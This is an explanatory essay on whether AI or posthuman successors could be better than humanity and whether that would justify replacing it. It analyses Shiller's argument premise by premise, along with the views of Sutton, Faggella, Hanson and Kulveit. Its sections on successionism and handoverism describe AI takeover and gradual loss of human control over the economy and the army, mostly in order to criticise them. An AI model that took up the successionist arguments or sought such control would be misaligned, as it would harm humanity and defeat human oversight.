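# Could posthuman successors be better than humanity, and would that justify replacing it?

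## The question and the terms it needs

Humans may one day have successors, beings that humans have built or that their descendants have become, who live on when no humans are left. Some philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have argued that such beings could be better than humans, free of the cruelty and destructiveness that mark human history, and that this could justify letting them replace humanity. The question is whether humans should let kinder and wiser beings replace them, if such beings could exist.

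This question contains three others: whether a successor could be better than humanity, whether its being better would justify the replacement, and whether anyone could know beforehand that it would be better. A person might think a gentler species is possible and still deny that anyone has the right to remove humanity to make way for it. Another might accept that a better species would have a claim to take humanity's place, but doubt that humans could recognise one before the replacement became irreversible. Anyone who wants to go ahead with replacement needs a yes, or something close to it, to all three questions.

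### Posthumans, successors and replacement

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans have made, and whose capacities or nature differ so much from theirs that it no longer counts as human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) uses a less demanding definition, under which a posthuman is any being with at least one general capacity far beyond what a present-day human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three: staying healthy and active, thinking, and emotion, by which he means enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people. His example is a person who has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, plays new kinds of games with friends and helps to run a voluntary organisation that reduces animal suffering. He claims that such a life, which does not involve replacing anyone, would be very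 good for the person living it, and he expressly leaves aside what posthumans would do to the society around them. He also notes that being posthuman could be good even if becoming posthuman would not be good for existing humans.

A successor is a posthuman or artificial kind of being that would take humanity's place. Replacement means that *Homo sapiens* ends and a successor uses its place and resources. Posthumans living alongside humans would not count as replacement, nor would a plague that left the planet empty. In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes at least six types of human extinction. Replacement is what Torres calls "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, without "final extinction", in which it disappears and leaves no successors.

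Replacement could happen by alteration or by construction. Humans could alter themselves over many generations, through genetic or other changes, until their descendants belonged to a different species. Each generation would bring up the next, nobody would have to die early, and *Homo sapiens* would not end on any particular day. Or humans could build new beings that never had human parents. Both kinds would then exist at once, at least for a time, and somebody would have to decide who gets the land and the energy and what happens to the people already alive. An argument that gradual alteration is harmless therefore does little to show that construction is harmless too.

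Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's memories, values and consciousness from a brain to a computer, falls somewhere between continuing humanity and replacing it. Its supporters regard it as a way for people to survive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin doubts that it would be. The uploaded mind would think far faster, have different senses and never have to forget anything. Rubin compares its connection to the original person with an adult's connection to the baby they cannot remember having been.

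### Better and justified

Evaluative claims are about what is good, bad, better or worse. Deontic claims are about what people may, must or must not do. Suppose a skilled gardener lives next door to a family whose plot is all weeds. If she had the plot, she would grow roses and vegetables that the whole street would enjoy. "The plot would be better in her hands" is an evaluative claim, and it may well be true. It does not follow that she may take the plot or that the family must give it to her, which are deontic claims.

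Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the same distinction in *The case for strong longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill separate the thesis that far-future effects matter most to the value of an option from the thesis that those effects matter most to what people ought to do, and they argue separately for the second. The distinction matters less to a classical utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Most other moral theories allow that an outcome could be better even though nobody is permitted to bring it about.

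"Justify" is also ambiguous. It can mean that humans would be permitted to make way for a successor, or that they would be obliged to. Permission is a much weaker conclusion, so an argument may establish it without establishing an obligation.

### Who counts as humanity

In the narrow sense, humanity is only *Homo sapiens*. In the broad sense, it also includes any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. A being's moral status is how much, and in what ways, its interests count for its own sake. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes two definitions that go beyond the species. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" in the broad sense, for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with "at least comparable moral status". Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", with no condition about moral status, so an intelligent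 machine that felt nothing and had no interests of its own might still qualify.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, thinks both the narrow and the broad senses include too much. Against the narrow sense, she imagines in *‘Humanity’* a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science, and she doubts that humanity has survived. She also rejects the broad senses, because she denies that uploads or AI could carry humanity on, however much they achieved. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

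If humanity is extinct once nothing that fits the definition remains, the four definitions give these verdicts:

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a new species with minds like their own | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Depends on whether the new bodies count as human |
| AI with moral status comparable to that of humans replaces them | Extinct | Survives, if the AI counts as life | Survives, if the AI counts as a descendant | Extinct |
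| Intelligent AI without moral status replaces them | Extinct | Survives, if the AI counts as life | Extinct | Extinct |

So two people can both say "we must avoid human extinction" and want opposite things. One wants *Homo sapiens* to continue. The other would be content, or even pleased, to see it replaced by a worthy successor, and would not call that extinction. Torres calls this kind of agreement superficial, and the table supports that. Using the broad definition doesn't imply a wish for replacement. Greaves and MacAskill give theirs in a footnote to an estimate of how many future lives there may be, to specify which lives count. Nor does the broad definition make a violent replacement harmless. If an AI killed more than eight billion people and then counted as "humanity" itself, the event would still be a horrible catastrophe, though Torres observes that it would be closer to genocide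 than to omnicide, the murder of everyone.

The word "us" also needs defining. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli points out that writers on threats to "us" seldom explain what sort of thing "we" are, and compares two answers. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which at present depends on such an organism. Sauchelli imagines descendants who belong to a new species but speak some of today's languages, appreciate today's culture and have minds much like those of people now. Many people would hesitate to call that our extinction. An animalist can agree with them only by loosening the theory so that "us" includes organisms of other species with the right ancestry.

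Even the loosened version excludes machines. Sauchelli tests it with people who survive an environmental collapse by gradually replacing most of their bodies with non-biological parts, keeping only their brains or nervous systems. The animalist has to count this as extinction, although the people might feel they had survived. On the psychological approach, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds require. An ordinary computer is ruled out if consciousness needs living tissue, but some AI systems could qualify if the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. Sauchelli doubts that any present system does, because he is not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. He adds that an AI could deserve moral recognition without being one of us, as many animals do.

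Even if a successor counted as one of us, that would settle less than it seems to. A newly built mind might be the same kind of thing as a human mind, but no living person would survive through it, just as no one survives through a stranger born after their death. Whether the successor belongs to "us" affects how we describe the future after replacement, but the people alive beforehand still face whatever replacement does to them.

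### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres calls the process by which a species ends "Going Extinct" and the state of no longer existing "Being Extinct". The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead. A person may fear the pain of dying but not the thought of being dead, or may fear both.

The difference between the two is clearest when extinction is peaceful. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last humans died of old age about 120 years later. Nobody's life would have been cut short, so someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of Going Extinct would have little to object to. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness that would then never exist. Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons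 and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future generations from existing.

If a successor replaces humanity, the method still determines how good or bad Going Extinct is, and it could range from quiet childlessness to massacre. But the successor would exist afterwards, which affects how bad Being Extinct is. If Being Extinct is bad because future happiness, knowledge or art would be lost, the successor might supply these things, perhaps in greater quantity. A peaceful replacement could therefore satisfy someone who cares only about suffering and early death, and also someone who cares only about how much value the future holds. It would not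 satisfy someone who values the continuation of *Homo sapiens* for its own sake, and much of the dispute over replacement is about whether that attitude is reasonable.

### A short history of the question

For most of Western history, hardly anyone could have asked this question. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons. People believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete order of creatures in which a perfect God would let no link go missing, and they believed God's plan did not allow humanity to disappear. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christianity later lost influence among the educated.

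In June 1863 Samuel Butler, the future author of *Erewhon*, wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, to ask what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth". His answer, in *Darwin among the Machines*, was machines, which he expected to be morally superior as well as stronger: "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice, no impure desires" would disturb them. Humans would lose their supremacy but would not be replaced. They would live on in the machines' care, as horses and dogs live in the care of humans, and would probably be better off for it. Butler still refused to make way for these morally better successors, and ended the letter, half in jest, by calling for the destruction of every machine.

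In Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), the successors are biological. The novel follows 18 human species over two billion years, some naturally evolved and others, in Darling's summary, "the product of eugenics". In one passage (HiLobrow, *Last and First Men (3)*), the Great Brains, an artificial and cold-natured species, design a new kind of human with a gift for altruistic love that they can never feel themselves. In Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), the designer of a gentler kind of human is also a mass killer.

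Roboticists, above all Hans Moravec, brought the idea out of fiction in the 1980s. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it. In an early reply in The New Atlantis, Rubin asked whom Moravec meant by "we" and "us" when he promised "us" survival. From about 2000, bioethicists were debating the enhancement of existing people and their children. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) describes the two camps. Transhumanists wanted enhancement technologies to be widely available, with individuals and parents free to choose whether to use them. Bioconservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama feared for human dignity and often favoured broad bans. This debate was mostly about what people may do to themselves and their children, which is a separate question from whether another species should replace humanity.

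AI has since made that further question central. Successionists hold that AI should take humanity's place, even at humanity's expense. Torres maintains that the idea of a digital future for humanity is widespread in the technology sector, and that some people there welcome the replacement of the species in the near future. Torres cites only one book for the second claim, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which is evidence that the view exists but not of how many people hold it. The dispute was continuing in July 2026, when Torres warned in *The Nation* that many people were growing used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

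Advocates of succession make different claims, so a test of the argument has to begin with what each of them has claimed and then set out the premises. The next step is to examine the factual and practical premises, which concern how bad humanity's record is and whether anyone could design cruelty out of a successor. The standard by which a successor would count as better follows, along with the question of whether humans may favour humanity even over something better. Comparing the two futures is useful only after that, and the comparison has to deal with uncertainty about consciousness and with enormous totals. A favourable comparison would not settle whether replacement is justified, which also depends on consent and killing, and it would leave the problem of judging any of this in advance.

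## The different claims made for succession

People who favour succession make at least five claims: that AI would be humanity's child, that its takeover is inevitable, that it would extend consciousness further than humans can, that it would live or behave better, and that it could survive a catastrophe that ends humanity. Each claim needs a different test. A machine could be humanity's child and still be unable to be happy, for example, and a sound forecast that machines will take over would not show that anyone should welcome it.

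### AI as humanity's child

Moravec called future intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". In a passage quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he says he is less alarmed than many people because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, also compares AIs to children. He expects people to guide and teach them, and expects them to then grow into beings of their own.

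One argument for succession compares AI systems to humanity's children. Good parents hope their children will outlive and perhaps surpass them, so perhaps humanity should hope the same for AI. But people already have children. As Kulveit points out, most people want their own children to inherit the future, and successionism denies them that. If a couple left their house to a robot they had built and called it their third child, their two daughters could still ask why they had to move out.

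The economist Robin Hanson thinks that future AI will literally be descended from humans. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he treats inheritance through DNA as a special case of Darwinian selection. Selection can act on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency, and Hanson calls the later things "descendants" of the earlier ones. Human culture has evolved in this way for hundreds of thousands of years, as people have influenced one another's behaviour without changing one another's DNA. AI is now inheriting almost everything it can from human culture, so by this definition it descends from humans. Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He concludes that future AI should be classed as a descendant rather than a rival.

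Hanson defines descendants very broadly. A novel counts as a descendant of its author, and so do the novels that other people write under its influence. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles count too, though Hanson considers them poor descendants because they share few features with the kicker and soon stop rolling. So being a descendant isn't enough to deserve much indulgence. According to Hanson, the descendants most worth indulging inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and are the most likely to reproduce and spread. He expects advanced AI to do well by these criteria. But an AI that replaced humanity would do very badly on the harm criterion, because it would end the whole biological line.

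Hanson's contrast between descendants and rivals also holds only for now, because future AI doesn't exist yet and so can't be a rival to living humans. Once it exists, it may compete with the humans alive then for land and energy. It would then be both a descendant and a rival, and the two evolved habits would conflict.

The most important step in Hanson's argument is the inference that we should care about AI because it descends from us, and readers who replied beneath the essay disputed it. One observed that people care about particular people they have relationships with, and about humanity in general because of shared traits such as the capacity for human-like experience, but rarely about descendants merely as descendants. Another replied that stretching the word "descendant" to cover AI gives nobody a reason to extend to AI the care they feel for human offspring. These replies are convincing.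 Hanson describes what selection has led creatures to do, but the fact that a habit evolved is not in itself a good reason to follow it. For example, male lions that take over a pride have evolved to kill, in many cases, the cubs of the males they drove out.

### It will happen anyway

Sutton also regards succession as inevitable, and he sees no special worth in human DNA. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price counts him among the "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Price was used to optimists, who expected to align AI with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted a pause before it exterminated everyone. He was surprised to meet people who knew that AI might supplant humanity and asked what the big deal was.

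Proponents of the argument from inevitability usually begin with competition. Intelligence is useful, so companies and countries will keep building more capable AI, and no authority can stop them all. Eventually AI will be more capable than any human. More capable agents tend to gain resources and power, so AI will end up with most of both. Proponents conclude that humans can't prevent this and so should accept it.

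Even if all these forecasts are correct, the conclusion doesn't follow. Everyone's death is inevitable too, but that is no reason for doctors to stop treating patients, and it does not excuse murder. An inevitable event can be bad, and people can have duties about when and how it happens. If nobody can prevent succession, nobody has a duty to, because people can't have a duty to do the impossible. That removes one possible objection to standing aside, but it gives no reason to help succession along or to be glad of it.

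Some writers treat inevitability as a reason to hurry. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This would be a reason to hurry if going first let people improve the result. But then the result would still be partly open, and the argument would need separate evidence that hurrying would improve it.

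Unlike an eclipse, succession also depends partly on what people choose to do. AI companies need engineers, investors and the permission of governments. If enough of these people thought succession was wrong, it would become less likely, and if they all thought it was unstoppable, they might give up and so make the forecast come true. Yoshua Bengio, who did foundational work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI, responds to Sutton and to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He says that what they want is "playing dice with humanity's future". He would criminalise attempts to build AI systems that are designed to have their own self-interest and could overpower humans. Governments would find such a ban hard to enforce, but the argument from inevitability holds only if no ban, treaty or change of mind could prevent succession.

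Another version of the argument appeals to the direction of the universe. Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, and he thinks the outcome is almost certain to be good if humans let digital minds be free. But "natural" does not imply "desirable", since smallpox was natural. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. He describes it as a "meta-religion", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In the e/acc principles that Kulveit quotes, Verdon says the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). He wants to speed this process up. Even if the physics is right,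 it describes only what tends to happen. A star converts far more free energy into entropy than human civilisation does, but that doesn't make the star better.

Sutton's view of DNA doesn't supply the missing reason either. Someone can agree that a molecule has no special worth and still object to losing the people who carry it. The view does challenge the belief that *Homo sapiens* matters simply because of its genes, but most people who want humanity to continue are probably thinking of other things, such as their families, their languages and the people they know.

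### Carrying consciousness further

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, an episode of his podcast *The Trajectory*, Faggella describes his series of interviews as a search for the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Swimme, a cosmologist and the episode's guest, treats humanity as one expression of a much larger creative process and denies that humanity is the centre of value.

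In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI could be just a tool that helps humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

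In his own speech, Faggella compared consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame. He said it was perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry the flame now, but he thought something else might carry it better. AI might take it much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans could never imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't humans let it?

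The speech implies two requirements for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, or the flame would go out, and it must be able to spread or enrich conscious life beyond what humans can. Unless the wisdom in Faggella's definition rules out cruelty, a successor could meet both requirements and still treat other minds terribly. So his claim differs from the claim that a successor would be better because it was free of human vices, and a person could accept either without the other.

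The argument assumes that what matters is how much value there is and how rich it is, whoever enjoys it. Vox replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. The image of the torch also doesn't establish the case for replacement, because a runner can light a second torch without putting out the first. If consciousness is precious and AI can have it, that is a reason to add conscious AI to a world that still has humans. To justify replacing humans, Faggella would also have to argue that the two can't coexist, or that humans use up resources from which AI could produce much more value.

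His guests wanted different outcomes. One biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI and that AI would then direct its own evolution, though he accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said that AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This argument is closer to Moravec's kinship claim and has little to do with Faggella's flame. It would apply equally well to an AI that felt nothing.

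### Better lives and better behaviour

The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for replacing humanity with artificial beings because they could have better lives than humans. Designers might choose whatever physical and mental traits make a life go well, and leave out chronic pain, depression and old age. The planet's resources are finite, so energy and land that now support humans could instead support beings who would get more out of them. The argument works only if artificial beings can have lives that go well or badly for them, which may not be true of a machine without experiences. It also works only if a benefit to beings who don't yet exist can make up for a loss to people who do.

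A different argument appeals to how successors would behave. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* argues that evolution built much of basic human psychology, and that these innate capacities are chiefly responsible for many of humanity's worst ills, including abuse, discrimination and rape. The essay rejects the usual remedy, education, arguing that it either won't work or would require draconian social measures, and proposes a "Homo sapiens 2.0" instead. This proposal appears under the heading "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire suggesting that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, so readers may wonder how literally to take it.

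The reasoning assumes that human vices are too deep for education to remove, and that designers could leave them out of a new being. Someone might accept the first assumption and reject the second, particularly if the designers are humans with the same vices. The conclusion is about moral conduct, whereas Shiller's is about welfare, and a species could do well on one and badly on the other. It could be happy, for example, but cruel to every other animal.

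### Successors as insurance

The most cautious claim is that humans should prepare successors only in case humanity is doomed anyway. If an unpreventable disaster were about to end human life, the choice would be between a future with successors and a future with nobody. Creating successors would then be justified even if they were no better than humans, as long as a future with them was better than one with nobody.

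People can support this plan without wanting humans to go, just as they can write a will without wanting to die. But the case for it depends on humanity really being doomed, and a mistaken forecast could lead people to give up on a species that they might have saved. Building a successor would also take time, so people would have to start well before the disaster, and the unfinished successor might itself endanger humans.

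### Successionism and handoverism

All five claims differ from handoverism, the view that AI in positions of control may serve human interests best. Critics sometimes treat handoverists as successionists because both want AI to hold a great deal of power. But if AI rule turned out to be bad for humans, a handoverist would say that the plan had failed, while a successionist might consider the harm justified.

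Humans could hand power to AI in several ways. One is to build military AI that values democracy and would refuse to take part in a coup. This would preserve a safeguard, since a would-be tyrant today needs the cooperation of workers and soldiers, who can refuse, but AI may eventually do both jobs. A more ambitious scheme would let an AI run for president. Or each citizen could have an AI delegate that learned their political opinions and negotiated with everyone else's delegates, and the citizen could overrule it.

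The case for government by AI starts from the liberal idea that governments exist to help individuals achieve their own goals. People want fair courts, safe streets and honest officials, and if AI can provide these better than humans can, they have little reason to insist on human rulers. This argument assumes that developers can build AI that reliably serves people, and that good service is all people should want from a government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the second assumption. He argues that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions for thousands of years, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same objection applies to government by AI.

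Humans could also lose control without anyone arguing that they should. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that Dean Ball adapted from a Harvard lecture and that gives his own views, describes how this might happen. A company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people do, even people who use AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so the owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, competition forces humans to give up their leading role in commerce, and markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball does not claim to know what would happen next. Machines that held humans in high regard might share the wealth, or humans might gradually lose their influence over events, except perhaps for a few very rich people.

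A drift of this kind can happen without anyone deciding that AI is better than humanity, so an argument that AI is better would neither cause it nor justify it. Deliberate handover carries a similar risk, because once AI controls the army and the economy, humans may be unable to refuse whatever it does next, including replacing them. Supporters of handover therefore need to explain how people could take power back, or why they would never need to. But someone can support handover without thinking that humans should be replaced, and an argument for letting AI run a government doesn't support replacing the people it governs.

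### Why the ideas spread, and how far

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who work on advancing AI know the basic arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good people. This conflict is uncomfortable, and other things make it worse: grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, a wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of equating technological progress with improvement. An idea that eases the discomfort will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Successionism eases it very well because it casts AI builders as heroes and the end of humanity as a happy ending. People can put it together from familiar materials, such as guilt about human cruelty, the moral prestige of the fight against racism, and Moravec's description of machines as our children.

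Kulveit's account is plausible, but he supports it with quotations and does not test it. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among people closest to AI development, so one test would be whether successionism is more popular among them than among similar people in other industries.

Even a well-tested explanation of why people believe something wouldn't show that they were wrong. A patient may believe a diagnosis because it is encouraging, and the diagnosis may still be correct. One commenter on Kulveit's post calls it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and points out that somebody could write a similar post about the AI safety movement. Kulveit does consider successionism false and dangerous, and briefly lists some objections in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession may one day be desirable,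 and then act as if they had defended a much bolder one, that the kind of succession likely to happen by default would be good.

If his explanation is right, people in AI would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, so its popularity among them is poor evidence that it is true.

Nobody seems to have good figures on how popular successionism is. Vox denies that it is a fringe view, but its evidence is the guest list of the New York symposium and public gestures by prominent people, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen naming e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". This shows that successionism has influential sympathizers, but not what share of AI researchers agree with it. Attending the symposium didn't imply agreement, as Carson's speech showed. A useful survey would need a separate question for each claim, because a researcher may be certain that AI will take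 over and also be terrified of it.

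## The argument written out premise by premise

In 2017 the journal *Bioethics* published the most explicit academic case for replacing humanity, Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller does not number his premises, but his argument has this form:

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally.
2. They will be able to leave out human vices and frailties, so artificial beings could have much better lives than humans do.
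3. Resources are finite, and the resources that keep humans alive could do more good if they went to artificial beings.
4. If people can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
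6. Therefore, once such artificial beings are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller devotes only a paragraph to premise 5, but the argument fails without it, because the Future Beneficence Principle does not require people to make large sacrifices.

### Better minds and scarce resources

The things that matter morally in premise 1 include consciousness, emotion, the capacity for happiness, creativity, friendship and whatever free will humans have. Shiller admits he cannot properly defend the claim that artificial minds could be conscious, and gives only a short argument in a footnote. He argues that engineers are copying the work of neurons with growing success, and that if neurons control everything a person does, enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement would behave as a person does. It would then be hard to deny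 that they also felt what a person feels.

This argument best supports faithful copies of the human brain, the kind of artificial mind that Shiller least wants, since they would presumably have human tempers and prejudices too. The further designers depart from the brain to remove these faults or save energy, the less the comparison with neurons shows about whether the result is conscious.

Premise 2 starts from evolution, which favoured traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. Shiller blames evolution for stiff joints, failing minds, death, impossible desires, aggression, cruelty and bias against other groups. He includes cruelty because it makes lives go worse. He thinks an intelligent being need not have any of these problems and assumes designers could leave them out fairly easily.

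The resources in premise 3 are effort, land, energy and raw materials. Humans farm a large share of the Earth's land, and beings that did not eat would leave it free for other uses. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* goes further, arguing that digital minds may vastly surpass humans in numbers and in several other respects that bear on well-being. The paper connects this with Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Nozick used them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to give up everything for them. Shiller's successors likewise have a claim on resources because they would gain more from them, but he asks existing people to give up little.

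### The non-identity problem

Most people think it can be wrong to leave future generations a worse world. But many choices that affect the future also affect who will live in it. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and even a short delay would probably have produced somebody else. A major policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a century or two everyone alive is someone who wouldn't have existed without it. This makes it hard to say whom a bad policy harms. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

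Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes people in this case living slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. A woman born after 300 years is poor because of the community's choice, but her life is still worth living. If the community had conserved its resources, her ancestors would have had different children at different times, and she would almost certainly never have existed. So the choice did not make her, or anyone else alive in her time, worse off. According to the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. It seems to follow that the community did nothing wrong, which few people can believe.

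Replacement raises the same problem, because it would not move any individual from a worse life to a better one. If humans made way for artificial beings, the humans who would otherwise have been born would never exist, so they would not be rescued from ageing or cruelty. Nor would the artificial beings otherwise have lived worse lives. Shiller's principle therefore has to apply even when a choice changes who will exist, and he needs to give people a reason to accept it in that form.

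### From not harming to benefiting

Shiller starts from a principle he expects many readers to accept already, rather than from a theory of what people owe the future. Under this Future Nonmaleficence Principle, people should not benefit themselves in ways that do far greater harm to future generations, even if their choice changes who will exist. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer would not have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that there is no clear line between this principle and Future Beneficence, so anyone who accepts Nonmaleficence should also accept Beneficence.

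One could draw the line between doing and allowing. People who enrich themselves at others' expense make those lives worse, whereas people who refuse to make a sacrifice merely allow them to be worse than they might have been. Shiller replies that this distinction is suspect. He thinks it seems plausible because it tends to coincide with another, between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. Neither of his principles mentions intentions, so he concludes that intentions can't justify accepting one and rejecting the other.

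This reply is too quick. Suppose one factory owner dumps arsenic in a river to save money, and another refuses to pay for a filter that would remove naturally occurring arsenic from the water. Both foresee that people downstream will fall ill, and neither wants them to. Most people would judge the owner who dumped the arsenic much more harshly. Since the two have similar intentions, the natural explanation is that only the first poisoned the river. Shiller could say that this judgement is mistaken, as some philosophers would, but he would need to argue for that.

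Shiller then considers the distinction between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. The non-identity problem supports his case here, because a choice that decides who will exist seldom lowers the well-being of any particular future person. A rule against lowering future well-being therefore has to mean a rule against choosing the future with less well-being overall, and turning down an artificial utopia would break that rule. In a footnote he discusses measuring gains and losses against the course history would take by itself, but he doubts that there is such a course when the future depends so heavily on what people choose. This is a fair point, because having another generation of human children is also something people do.

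But the wrong in the climate example may have nothing to do with overall well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some philosophers think an act can harm or wrong a person without making that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. They can say that polluters wrong the people who will suffer from the heat, while people who decline to build an artificial utopia wrong nobody in this way, because its inhabitants never exist. They can therefore accept Nonmaleficence and reject Beneficence. But every human life contains some suffering, so they have to explain why it isn't wrong to have an ordinary child.

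Many people also believe that it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable, but not wrong to forgo creating one whose life would be happy. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this the asymmetry. Philosophers dispute whether the two beliefs are consistent, but anyone who holds both already treats harm and benefit differently when it comes to creating new lives.

Shiller could answer that somebody will live in the future either way, and that he only wants it to be whoever would live best, which is different from asking anyone to add happy people to the world. Some philosophers accept a limited rule like this: people should create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one, but only when the exchange is one for one. Their rule would favour replacing humanity with an equally large and happier artificial population, but not merely because the same resources could support many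 more artificial beings.

Shiller's other argument is that benefits must have some weight, because most large policies do both harm and good in the far future. If only the harms counted, people would have to reject nearly all of these policies, even those that did far more good than harm. But a benefit can make up for a harm without being a reason to act. A couple can be justified in having a child who will suffer from hay fever, because the rest of the child's life will make up for it, but it does not follow that a couple who want no children have any reason to have one.

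So the step from Nonmaleficence to Beneficence works for a utilitarian, who compares whole futures and doesn't treat harming as worse than failing to benefit. Non-utilitarians can reject the step and still condemn pollution.

People who want humanity to continue may have accepted Future Beneficence without noticing. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, report an exchange about the claim that humans should keep humanity going indefinitely because future people would benefit so much. Murphy, a critic of that claim, replied that it "opens the door" to human extinction. If descendants could enjoy greater goods by moving away from human nature, the same concern for their benefit would be a reason to move away from it.

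### Choosing a child and ending a species

Shiller compares his principle with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. For example, a couple with several embryos from fertility treatment would have reason to avoid one with a gene for a painful disease. Shiller extends this to artificial offspring, arguing that if they would have better lives than biological children, people who want the best for their children should give up natural reproduction. He considers it morally irrelevant that the offspring would be made of silicon and would not come from their parents' bodies.

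He doesn't rely on Savulescu's principle alone, because he thinks every generation that followed would add to the reasons for replacement. If humans could create a utopia that lasted for ever, its advantages would keep accumulating, so the reason to create it would be much stronger than the reason to have one healthier child.

The parallel also fails because the two choices differ in scale. Humanity continues whichever embryo the couple chooses, but Shiller wants the whole species to make the same choice, and something harmless for one family can be a serious loss when every family does it. A mountain village survives if one family leaves for a better life in the city, but if every family leaves for the same good reason, the village and its dialect disappear.

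The original principle is disputed too. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Parents may have some reason to want the best for their children without having a duty to produce the best child possible. Shiller is more careful, because he leaves open how strong the reason for replacement is. But if it is only one reason among others, a wish to have human children might outweigh it.

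### What Shiller does not claim

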